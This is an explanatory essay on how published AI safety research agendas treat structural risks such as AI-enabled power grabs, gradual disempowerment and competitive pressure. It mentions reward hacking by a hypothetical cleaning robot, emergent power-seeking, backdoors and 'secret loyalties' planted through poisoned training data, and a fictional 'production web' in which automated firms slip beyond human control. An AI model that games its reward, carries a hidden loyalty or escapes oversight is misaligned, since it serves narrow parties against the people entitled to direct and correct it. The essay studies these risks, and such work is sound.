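# How Technical AI Safety Problem Lists Treat Power Concentration and Gradual Disempowerment

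## What structural risks are, and how to tell whether a problem list covers them

A problem list in AI safety is a paper that sets out open research problems for other people to work on. Its authors may call it an agenda, a roadmap or a survey. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, and machine learning researchers have published such lists since 2016. Typical entries concern the behaviour of AI systems, such as how to stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal, how to test it, and how to find out what goes on inside it.

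Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or military power to a small group because that group controls advanced AI. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation they depend on. Either could happen even if every AI system worked as its makers intended, so it is unclear whether a list of technical problems should include them.

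### Who reads a problem list

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, written mainly to help junior researchers and newcomers find promising research directions. The technical parts require roughly the knowledge of a first-year graduate student in machine learning. The survey describes 18 challenges and lists more than 200 related research questions, each about the size of a dissertation topic.

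Lists also guide research funding. In the undated document *AI alignment topics*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed subjects for a particular stream of funding and warned that the selection would lean towards topics he considered important. The funding was for work on existential risk from "irreversible unintended effects on society's trajectory". A group that used AI to take over a country would intend that effect, so a proposal to study that danger would fit his wording badly.

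Omitting a problem from the lists can matter because newcomers have few other ways to judge what counts as AI safety research. A student who wants to work on an omitted problem must write the research question, find the literature and persuade a supervisor or grant committee that the subject belongs to the field. It is hard to tell how strong this effect is, since students also pick up topics from colleagues, blog posts and separate papers.

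### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019, people usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national security website Lawfare, that this division left something out. They define misuse as unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, such as making a deepfake video to disrupt politics. An accident happens when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed.

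Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the environment and the incentives in which people act. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped cause and widen the war. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways contributed, but the example illustrates the structural perspective either way.

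They also suggested telling the perspectives apart by asking what change would have prevented the harm. The case looks like misuse if a different motive in one malicious person would have prevented it, and like an accident if a more careful engineer would have. In a structural case, changing any one person's behaviour barely changes the risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set off the slide.

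AI and the structures around it affect each other. AI can change the situation decision-makers face. If better data analysis let one state locate another's hidden nuclear forces, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing structures can also make AI more dangerous. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

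The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point and adds that a category limited to risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The researcher Rohin Shah reads the term more strictly in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To him, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, which would exclude the Uber case because particular engineers made a dangerous choice. A definition closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and relations among people, firms and states, with or without a malfunction or a malicious user.

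### Three structural risks

An AI-enabled power grab happens when one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize illegitimate power. If they seize a state, it is an AI-enabled coup. A power grab involves bad intentions, as misuse does, but it is also a structural risk. Would-be usurpers existed before AI, but AI would change how many other people they need, and stopping one usurper would leave the same opportunity open to the next. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) also class the concentration of AI-enabled power as structural in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of AI policy in Africa whose classification scheme builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

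Another risk is the loss of human leverage, the influence people have because institutions need their work, consent, taxes or obedience. This dependence is central to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). States have relied on citizens for labour, tax revenue and military service, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Governments that live on oil revenue can become more independent of their citizens. Voting is a visible means of influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think that the influence people have from being needed may matter more. They think its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

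Researchers disagree about whether AI will erode this influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats gradual disempowerment as a hypothesis and criticises two versions of it, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. According to the paper, both versions assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A researcher can doubt the hypothesis and still think it deserves investigation, so the dispute does not decide whether the subject belongs on a problem list.

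Competitive pressure is the incentive for developers or states to cut safety work or oversight, even if they would prefer to keep it, because rivals may otherwise overtake them. The disabled brake at Uber is an example within one company. For states, Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an operational advantage from machine speed. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that hand decisions to AI.

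These risks can make one another worse. Competition gives institutions a reason to replace people, and people who are replaced lose leverage. A population without leverage is easier to rule by force.

### An obedient army and civil service

Suppose a government replaces its soldiers, police officers, tax inspectors and clerks with AI systems. The systems obey every order as the government means it, they never break down, and no outsider can tamper with them.

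Suppose that, before the change, a president cancels an election and orders the army to clear protesters from the capital. Generals must relay the order, soldiers must carry it out, clerks must publish the decree, and inspectors must keep collecting the taxes that pay for everything. Any of them can refuse or delay. Kulveit and colleagues note that security forces can disobey as organisations or as individuals, and that a government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it recruits them. This leverage often works without anyone using it, because a president who expects refusal may never give the order.

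After the change, the president gives the same order and the systems carry it out. Nobody remains whose refusal would stop it.

There has been no accident, because every system did what its operator wanted. The systems also have intent alignment, which means they try to do what a specified human actor intends, in this case the government. Better intent alignment leaves the protesters worse off, since an unreliable army would have been harder to use against them.

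The president is malicious, so one could still classify the case as misuse. But suppose instead that an honest government bought the systems because they were cheaper than staff and a neighbouring state had bought them first, and that it never gives an unlawful order. The citizens still lose their leverage when the government stops needing them, before anyone is harmed. From then on, their protection depends on the goodwill of this government and every later one.

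Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the same mechanism in a January 2026 document on how Claude should behave. It wrote that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that advanced AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. That would restore a check on rulers, but the check would depend on how a company had trained its model to recognise legitimate authority rather than on the conscience of many separate people.

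The example also assumes that the AI systems answer to the government alone, without which the loss of leverage would not be complete. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A country whose courts could suspend the AI army, or whose parliament had to confirm certain orders before the systems would act, would keep some of the leverage it had before. Who can give a system orders and who can stop it are partly questions of technical design, so engineers as well as constitutional lawyers can work on them.

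### Whose intent counts

Intent alignment, like loyalty, is a relation to a particular person or group, so calling an AI system aligned is incomplete without naming that party. The AI army, for example, is aligned with the president but not with the people in the square.

The incompleteness is easy to miss in ordinary speech. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano first described intent alignment as an AI trying to do what "you" want, and a few sentences later as an AI trying to do what "we" want. The shift mattered little in context, because he was contrasting an aligned system with one that worked against humanity as a whole, for example by filling the future with paperclips. Such a system fails both the user and everyone else. The difference between "you" and "we" matters when one person's wishes conflict with other people's, as in a power grab.

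To simplify their discussion, Anwar and colleagues defined alignment in terms of the intent of the language model's developer rather than its user. They acknowledged that a developer could use alignment to make a system more dangerous, and that the term does not cover disagreement between developers and everyone else, which they called a very important issue. They defined a safe system as one unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, and said that this definition does not cover intentional harm.

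These definitions treat the two versions of the example differently. The president who cancels the election does intentional harm, which falls outside safety in this sense, and his systems could be perfectly aligned with the developer's wishes if the state had built them itself. The honest government plans no harm, so the citizens' loss of leverage could count as a safety problem if that loss is a harm, but Anwar and colleagues give no criteria for deciding whether it is. The definitions therefore exclude power grabs more firmly than they exclude gradual disempowerment.

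Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, to mean how well an AI system or a social system, such as a state, satisfies what humans want. In this sense, the army may do everything its commander asks while the state becomes less aligned with its citizens. They conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to prevent disempowerment.

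### Three levels of treatment

The table distinguishes three levels of treatment, because a yes-or-no test would count both a clause in an introduction and a full research programme as coverage. The last column uses invented wording to show how the obedient army might appear at each level.

| Level | What the reader finds | The obedient army as an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | A clause or sentence, often among the reasons for doing safety research | "Advanced AI could also concentrate power in few hands." |
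| Own heading | A section or subsection on the risk | A page on AI and state power that describes the danger |
| Research problem | A question with a direction to pursue | "How can several institutions share control of an AI system, so that it refuses an order from only one of them?" |

A problem list can spend several pages on a danger under its own heading without proposing any research, and it can put a usable research question under a heading about something else. Anwar and colleagues aimed for the highest level of coverage for all their challenges. They gave the motivation, background and related work for each, then discussed directions for future research.

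A problem list covers a structural risk only to the extent that it addresses the mechanism behind the risk, whatever terms it uses. For example, a question about how AI will affect wages concerns income, and it addresses human leverage only if it extends to what political influence people will have once nobody needs their work. Similarly, research on detecting AI-generated propaganda may help against a coup without addressing why AI would make coups easier.

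Reading a problem list this way shows what its authors presented to others as work to do, but it can't show what they privately thought important. Iluobe and Selvan faced a similar limit. They hand-coded 35 speeches, press releases and public statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies, for attention to different risks. They found little on power concentration or democratic erosion, and cautioned that public framing can shape agendas without reflecting what governments carry out.

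Researchers may leave a danger they worry about off a problem list because it fails the inclusion criterion, the stated or implied rule for what goes in. In their 2024 survey, Anwar and colleagues gave priority to challenges that were unambiguous, ready for research and highly relevant to current and forthcoming language models. David Krueger, the survey's last-named author, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* a few months later, so a thin passage on power in the survey would be poor evidence that he thought the subject unimportant.

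## 2016 to 2021: lists about systems that malfunction

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems that they considered ready for experiments. The paper covers only accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people give a machine learning system the wrong objective function, train it carelessly or make other mistakes in building it. An objective function is the formula that scores a system's performance, and training pushes the system towards a high score.

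"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorted five problems by where the mistake occurs and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two problems come from a wrong objective. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects), or it may switch off its own vision because it earns reward for seeing no mess (reward hacking). A third arises when the objective is right but impractical to check often, since the robot can't ask the staff about every object before throwing it away (scalable oversight). The other two arise from learning. A robot that experiments with mopping should not try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and methods it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

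In all five problems, a designer wants something harmless and the robot does something else. The obedient army described earlier has none of these faults because it does what its government wants, and a government that solved all five would get a more reliable army.

Amodei and colleagues knew they were leaving subjects out. They wrote, "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy," before turning to accidents as another class of problem. Near the end, they gave each omitted subject one question and a few references. Under "Abuse" they asked how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack or harm others, and under "Policy" they asked how to predict and respond to its economic and social consequences.

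Amodei and colleagues also left out extreme scenarios, although much of the public discussion had been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen objectives. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They preferred to describe the risk through practical problems with current techniques.

### Penalising a machine's influence

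The 2016 list comes closest to discussing power in a proposal for preventing side effects. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a robot should avoid positions from which it could easily do damage, even if it has no plan to do any. For example, they would prefer that it not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. To train a robot this way, engineers need a numerical measure of its potential influence.

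The candidate was empowerment, a quantity from information theory. The mutual information between two variables measures, in bits, how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. Empowerment is the largest mutual information possible between an agent's future actions A and the future state S of its environment:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

The maximum is over every probability distribution the agent could use to choose its actions. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different outcomes. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and getting the key would give it more. Researchers had often rewarded simulated agents for gaining empowerment, which led the agents to avoid walls and pick up keys. Amodei and colleagues instead proposed penalizing empowerment, to give a robot a reason to avoid having influence.

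*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* explains that penalizing an agent's empowerment would not quite work as written, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment rather than how much the effects matter. Suppose an agent can either press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. With two possible actions, it has at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. A robot that could set each of ten desk lamps on or off in a single step would have 1,024 options and up to ten bits, so the penalty could be ten times as large for the lamps as for the blackout.

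Empowerment can also overstate an agent's influence. If someone writes down everything the agent does, each action leaves a different record, so empowerment reaches its maximum even if nothing else changes. Penalizing empowerment could even encourage damage, since a robot might destroy a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. Amodei and colleagues left the search for a better measure to future research.

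This proposal treats influence as a property of the robot. The calculation includes the robot's actions and their effects but not who gives the robot its orders. A government could own a hundred thousand robot soldiers, each with very little empowerment, and the penalty would not reflect the power the government gained.

Amodei and colleagues did not apply the empowerment measure to people, but the mathematics would allow it. Suppose the actions are a president's orders to hold or cancel an election, and the state is what then happens. If officials sometimes refuse to cancel it, the order is a less reliable guide to the outcome, and the president's empowerment is below one bit. Replacing the officials with machines that always obey would raise it to one bit. The officials' ability to refuse would therefore count as noise between the order and its result. The measure would still need to be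 changed, because it would value control over an election no more highly than control over a desk lamp.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" separately describes the real goal as avoiding negative externalities, meaning costs that fall on others. Ideally, a machine would understand everyone affected and avoid harming their interests. An army of such machines might refuse to clear protesters from a square. But the main technique the paper cites has a machine work with one human towards that human's goals, and the paper describes practical systems that could protect everyone affected as a long way off.

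### Why the first list was narrow

In 2016 many AI researchers were impatient with talk of long-term risk. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recalled in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016) that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Conn was introducing a conversation with Dario Amodei about the new list. Amodei said he had wanted a middle ground between scattered technical papers and warnings about machines smarter than humans. He said that researchers who worked on systems similar to existing ones could test an idea, see which part was wrong and try again.

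Amodei thought the approach had won over some sceptics. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, had praised the authors in the press. Amodei believed such critics had mostly objected to vagueness, and that the list answered them with problems a researcher could write a paper about. When the list came out, Chris Olah made a similar case in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and called for grounding the concerns in real machine learning research.

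Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic. In a conversation Anthropic recorded among its co-founders, one of them described the 2016 list as "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. The speaker had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. In retrospect, the speaker thought the authors had not really chosen the right problems, but that the list had mattered as a way to build consensus.

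This is a good defence of leaving out superintelligence, but a weaker one for leaving out economics and policy. Researchers could study automation and competition between firms without imagining superintelligent machines, and the paper cited research on automation and jobs. Those subjects were harder to include because the list was meant for people who run machine learning experiments.

In a conversation that Conn published, Amodei told the risk researcher Seth Baum that he was himself interested in the economic impact of machine learning. He saw research as a process of specialisation and did not mind if even a large fraction of the field left social impact to others, provided that enough people worked on it. That condition matters for structural risks. A narrow list does little harm if somebody else describes the remaining problems in equal detail, but a one-line question about policy gave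 newcomers little to start from.

### The 2016 problems in real cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the five problems from the 2016 list, found deployed systems that fitted the descriptions, and asked what else had gone wrong. The workshop paper cites nothing later than 2020, so it reflects the debate before the 2021 list.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of safe exploration with two fatal crashes, one of a Tesla in Florida in 2016 and one of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Both companies were collecting data on public roads to improve their software, and in both cases people did not properly use a safety mechanism that existed. Uber's managers could review the behavior of the people supervising its cars but rarely did, and Raji and Dobbe report that US investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. The Tesla driver could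 have overridden the car but relied on it too much and did nothing.

These cases match the 2016 problem only loosely. Amodei and colleagues meant a machine that tries unfamiliar actions in order to learn, whereas here companies tested unfinished products on the public. This difference supports Raji and Dobbe in one respect, since someone who looks only at how the machine explores would miss the company's decision to put it on the road.

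Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight was an advisory tool for cancer treatment, based on IBM's Watson, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool drew on medical guidelines and published studies. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their lung cancer guidelines in response, but Watson's recommendations stayed the same. Raji and Dobbe concluded that some tasks are poorly suited to machine learning.

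The case most relevant to power is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed private records and led subscribers to sue. Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without the unusually strong protection US law gave video records. They argued that people who control an AI system usually have more money and social standing than the people it affects, and sometimes set its priorities knowing that others will suffer. A harm that a company knowingly accepts is not an accident as Amodei and colleagues defined it, and calling it a side effect hides the company's decision to accept it.

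The four cases show that the 2016 definition leaves out real failures, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how common such failures are. Raji and Dobbe wanted researchers to study mistakes in engineering practice, check their theories against actual cases, and give affected communities meaningful ways to dissent. The last proposal concerns power directly, but they offered it as a theme for discussion, and their examples involve companies' dealings with customers, drivers or badly paid workers rather than a group taking over a state.

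### Competitive pressure in the 2021 list

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was written to revise and expand the 2016 collection, which two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on. It divided the field into four areas. Robustness is the ability to withstand attacks and rare events, monitoring is the detection of misuse and unexpected behaviour, and alignment is the building of systems that represent human values and pursue them safely. The new area, systemic safety, is the use of machine learning to reduce dangers in the setting where AI systems operate.

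Hendrycks and colleagues gave competition a prominent place in the introduction, warning that it may push companies and regulators to take shortcuts on safety. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing pressured inspectors and made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The researchers also wrote that strict regulation almost always comes after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or fear of foreign competitors may obstruct it.

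Their answer was more safety research. If researchers make safety measures cheaper and quicker, companies have less to gain from skipping them, and if solutions already exist, regulators can demand more. This could help, because a firm is more likely to accept a delay of a week than one of a year. But the research doesn't change the reward for finishing first, so a firm in a close race could still skip precautions.

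Under systemic safety, where a reader would expect research on the pressure itself, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed two lines of work. The first is cybersecurity tools that detect intruders and find and repair weaknesses in software. The second is systems that help political leaders and military commanders make better decisions by forecasting events and pointing out considerations they have missed. Hendrycks and colleagues had the Cold War in mind, when nuclear weapons worked reliably but misunderstanding and political turbulence nearly led to catastrophe.

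Better forecasts might keep a leader from escalating a crisis by mistake, so this research is relevant to rivalry between states. It is less useful in a case like Boeing's, because a company can predict a danger correctly and still accept it to avoid losing sales. Hendrycks and colleagues came closer to that problem in two sentences suggesting that systemic safety might also include auditing tools for regulators and the use of machine learning to help parties cooperate, but they developed neither idea. They considered policy and governance work integral to safety, but concentrated on machine learning experiments because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

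An appendix gives a further clue to what they meant by systemic safety. It marks work on five of their twelve problems as directly reducing "institutional and societal risks", a category adapted from a US Department of Defense framework. The category covers threats to the ability of institutions to act efficiently, prudently and with good information. It does not cover whether institutions answer to anyone, so a dictatorship could meet its standard.

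### Owners, deference and backdoors

The 2021 list went further than the 2016 one by considering who chooses a system's goals. Amodei and colleagues had started from a designer with a harmless task in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that companies which do not solely pursue the public interest may choose the goals of powerful systems, and that using advanced machine learning to maximise wealth may sharply worsen inequality. This raises the question of whose intent an aligned system serves. They discussed it for a paragraph, then turned to the technical problems that would remain "even if societal issues are resolved". All their research directions on alignment concern these technical problems.

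Elsewhere in the list, Hendrycks and colleagues again treated power as something machines may acquire. They suggested detecting and reducing power-seeking that emerges in AI systems as an unintended goal. They also worried that people who can't tell when to trust a model may "cede too much control" to it. Their remedy was to calibrate models, so that events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. This would help people who hand over control by misjudgement, but gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues later described it, can happen without misjudgement, because firms hand over decisions when doing so is profitable. Better calibration could make handing over decisions more attractive.

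Hendrycks and colleagues' passage on backdoors is the most useful one for someone worried about a power grab, although they did not present it that way. A model with a backdoor behaves normally except in circumstances an attacker has chosen. Their example is a face recognition system that controls access to a building and admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant a backdoor by placing altered text or images where developers will collect training data, or by changing the model's parameters directly. Because many products build on the same few models, a backdoor in one model could spread to many products.

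The proposed research included better detectors, contests between teams that hide backdoors and teams that look for them, and methods for removing backdoors from a model. It also specifically included defences against backdoors that someone inserts by hand. An insider at an AI company could use much the same method to plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group against the people entitled to direct it. Methods for finding backdoors might therefore stop a plotter from secretly taking control of an army's AI systems, but they would not help against a president whom the army openly obeys.

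### How the two lists score

The table applies the three levels of treatment (mentioned, own heading, research problem) to each structural risk.

| Risk | 2016 list | 2021 list |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled power grab | Not mentioned; the nearest entry is a one-line question about misuse | Not mentioned; backdoor detection is a research problem that bears on hidden control |
| Loss of human leverage | Not mentioned; the nearest entry is a one-line question about economic and social consequences | Not mentioned; the nearest passages concern inequality and undue deference to models |
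| Competitive pressure | Not mentioned | Mentioned, as a reason to do safety research |

Some of these grades are debatable. A generous reader could count the 2016 question about economic and social consequences as a mention of lost leverage, since those consequences might affect leverage. The 2021 discussion of competition is much more than a passing clause and includes a diagnosis, an example and a proposed remedy, but it has no heading of its own and no research question about how to change the incentive.

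Both lists cited a broader precedent, a 2015 article on research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark that included AI's economic impact alongside robustness and machine ethics. Hendrycks and colleagues also cited a 2020 agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, and noted that it discusses safety when an AI system has several stakeholders.

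## 2020 to 2023: structural risk is described in separate papers

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which Hendrycks and colleagues cited in their 2021 list, contains much of what that list left out. It proposes 29 directions for technical research that might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. Critch and Krueger wrote it for AI researchers who already had some interest in that danger, so it is a problem list as well as a paper about risk.

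They included any research direction that could in some way help humanity survive, even if researchers would probably pursue it for other reasons, and followed each one with a passage on the harm it might do. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed extinction at length. The likely causes they named included the subject's association with science fiction and computer scientists not being in the habit of writing about the harm new technology might do.

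ARCHES concentrates on extinction because extinction is concrete and most people agree that it would be bad. It leaves out futures in which people survive but do not flourish. Its scope would therefore exclude a permanent dictatorship whose subjects survive, but include a loss of human leverage that could end in extinction.

### Prepotence

The central concept in ARCHES is prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Critch and Krueger preferred this idea to "superintelligence" because a technology need not outthink people at everything to become unstoppable, just as a virus can kill an animal without being smarter than it. They named three abilities that might be enough to make a technology prepotent: doing science and engineering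 better than the world's experts combined, copying itself faster than people can respond, and persuading nations to hand over their resources.

People need particular temperatures, air, water and food, whereas machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore be worse for people than for machines. Critch and Krueger concluded that a prepotent technology would probably be fatal unless people made a serious effort to prevent it.

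An army of machines that obeys a president is not prepotent, because humanity could still stop it if everyone, including the president, agreed to. The definition compares AI with all of humanity, so it does not cover one group of people gaining power over the rest.

Critch and Krueger did suggest an extension for that case. Two populations might want to keep either from becoming "relatively prepotent" towards the other, perhaps by signing a treaty. Enforcing the treaty would require a theory that predicts when extra computing resources let one side dominate. Researchers could start by measuring how processing speed and memory translate into winning in competitive games, though such experiments might also produce AI systems that are good at domination. The suggestion is only a few sentences long, but it is a research question about power concentration with a direction to pursue, which the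 2016 and 2021 lists lacked.

### From one human and one AI to many of each

Critch and Krueger describe using AI as delegating tasks to AI systems. They distinguish four cases by the number of people and systems involved. A company or state can count as one person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one.

| Who delegates to what | Directions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One human, one AI | 12 | Make a system's decisions easier to explain |
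| One human, many AIs | 8 | Build systems that allow for the existence of their own copies |
| Many humans, one AI | 5 | Give several parties control over whether a system runs |
| Many humans, many AIs | 4 | Find economic roles in which nobody gains by replacing a person |

ARCHES said that most technical safety research had dealt with one human and one AI. It compared itself with five earlier agendas and judged that four of them, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, did not directly address systems that serve several parties. The exception was the 2015 article on research priorities, whose section on law and ethics could be read as addressing them. According to ARCHES, researchers had neglected such systems because the case of one human and one AI is simpler to think about and still hard to solve.

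Critch and Krueger did not expect the case of one human and one AI to last, a view they called the multiplicity thesis. If one party builds a powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may fall out over how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. The thesis implies that progress on the case of one human and one AI could do harm, because companies might release many systems before anyone understood how they would interact.

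People might manage this without technical preparation. Critch and Krueger cited the Montreal Protocol in support of that view, because states agreed to ban ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cited a counterexample, the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs owned by competing investors interacted and US share prices briefly collapsed. They did not claim to know which precedent was the better guide, but argued that it was wise to prepare.

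Even so, they gave the many-to-many case the fewest directions, partly because they listed each direction under the earliest case to which it applied.

### Sharing control of one system

Several of the research directions for many humans would help against a power grab, although Critch and Krueger proposed them to reduce rivalry between developers and to stop any one group from taking risks at everyone's expense.

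Their simplest example of shared control was a program that runs only after several people have entered passwords. Secure multi-party computation, a more general cryptographic tool, lets several parties carry out a calculation together without revealing their inputs to one another. The parties could also split a trained system into components and each keep one. If parliament held one component of the AI army and the president held another, the president could not send it into the square without parliament's cooperation.

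Critch and Krueger noted that the parties might withhold consent so often that the system became useless, and that anyone who could shut down a system society depended on could threaten to do so. Cryptography also does not settle the political question of who receives a component, and all the holders could belong to one faction.

Critch and Krueger also wanted to stop individual parties from modifying an AI system in ways that made it unsafe. They suggested, for example, that developers might work on a powerful system without being able to read all of its code. That could make it harder for an insider to plant a secret loyalty. But they warned that the same security could keep people from repairing a faulty system.

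### Roles that people could keep

ARCHES has a separate heading for economic displacement. In its scenario, autonomous corporations outcompete every human institution, then move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply one another with raw materials. If this economy could sustain itself without people, humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over it. The corporations' waste and resource use could then make the Earth uninhabitable, even though nobody had decided to build such an economy.

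This anticipates *Gradual Disempowerment* by five years but is narrower, because the only leverage at stake is bargaining power in trade.

Critch and Krueger proposed research on "human-compatible equilibria", roles in which there is little or no incentive to replace a person with an AI system. They started from a game in which two players each submit a computer program to play against the other's. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player wants to replace her own after seeing the other's.

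To apply this to a human H who deals with an AI system Q, researchers need a program P that models the human. Critch and Krueger informally defined a human-compatible equilibrium as a triple (H, P, Q) that meets two conditions:

- P and Q are in a program equilibrium.
- The way P plays against Q is an excellent predictor of the way H plays against Q.

A person may lose a role to a machine because they are slower, make worse decisions or are harder to inspect. The research is most promising for the last problem. Suppose a supplier's AI system gives a $20 discount to any buyer whose honesty it can check by reading its code. A firm then saves $20 per order by replacing its human negotiator with software. If the supplier's system could predict the negotiator well enough to trust her, it could offer her the discount too, and the firm would no longer have that reason to replace her.

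In 2019, Critch showed that programs that can prove things about each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. His method avoids the endless loop that can arise when each program reasons about the other's reasoning. Critch and Krueger suggested trying a similar approach with programs that model people.

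None of this would make people faster or cheaper. Critch and Krueger gave a trivial example of an equilibrium in which people are irreplaceable, a game that rewards only players who prove they are human. They asked whether this was the only sort of game with that property. If so, people will keep their roles only where a rule reserves the work for them, and the remaining problem will be keeping that rule in force.

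### Six kinds of accountability

Three years later, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified the ways in which AI could harm a whole society. They borrowed the method from fault trees, which safety engineers use to make sure they have considered every possible failure. Their questions concern the people who created the technology:

1. If no single group is mainly accountable for it, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
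2. If one group is accountable but expected no major effect on society, the impact is "bigger than expected".
3. If the group expected a large effect but no substantial risk, the impact is "worse than expected".
4. If it anticipated harm without intending any, it acted with wilful indifference.
5. If it intended harm and was not acting for a state, the case is criminal weaponization.
6. If it intended harm on behalf of a state, the case is state weaponization.

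The tree has no branch for power grabs. The president's coup with an AI army would count as state weaponization if the state had built the army for that purpose. If a company had built it in good faith and sold it to an honest government, the same coup would seem to belong under "worse than expected". The tree is better suited to harms without a single culprit, such as the flash crash, which erased more than a trillion dollars in US share value within minutes.

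### The production web

Critch and Russell illustrated diffusion of responsibility with a fictional story about a "production web". It unfolds as follows:

1. Researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies turn it into software that helps managers. The managers discover that it can do almost their entire job.
2. Within a few years, machines can do nearly any work faster and more cheaply than people. Goods become cheaper, most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country.
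3. Some companies insist on keeping human workers. They cannot match their competitors' prices, so they automate or close.
4. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from companies outside the group.
5. Auditors find few records that a person can follow. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
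6. People eventually agree that the companies are pursuing harmful objectives, but by then they depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out.

Critch and Russell attribute the handover to two competitive pressures. Companies automate to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close faster. The second pressure adds to the account in ARCHES, because it means a company run by people loses business even if its products are good.

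The story shows how such a process could work, but not how likely it is. Its ending depends on the fifth step. If boards could still direct their companies, the automated economy would serve its owners, and the outcome would be power concentration rather than everyone losing control. Better methods for understanding AI systems could therefore prevent that ending and still leave most people without leverage.

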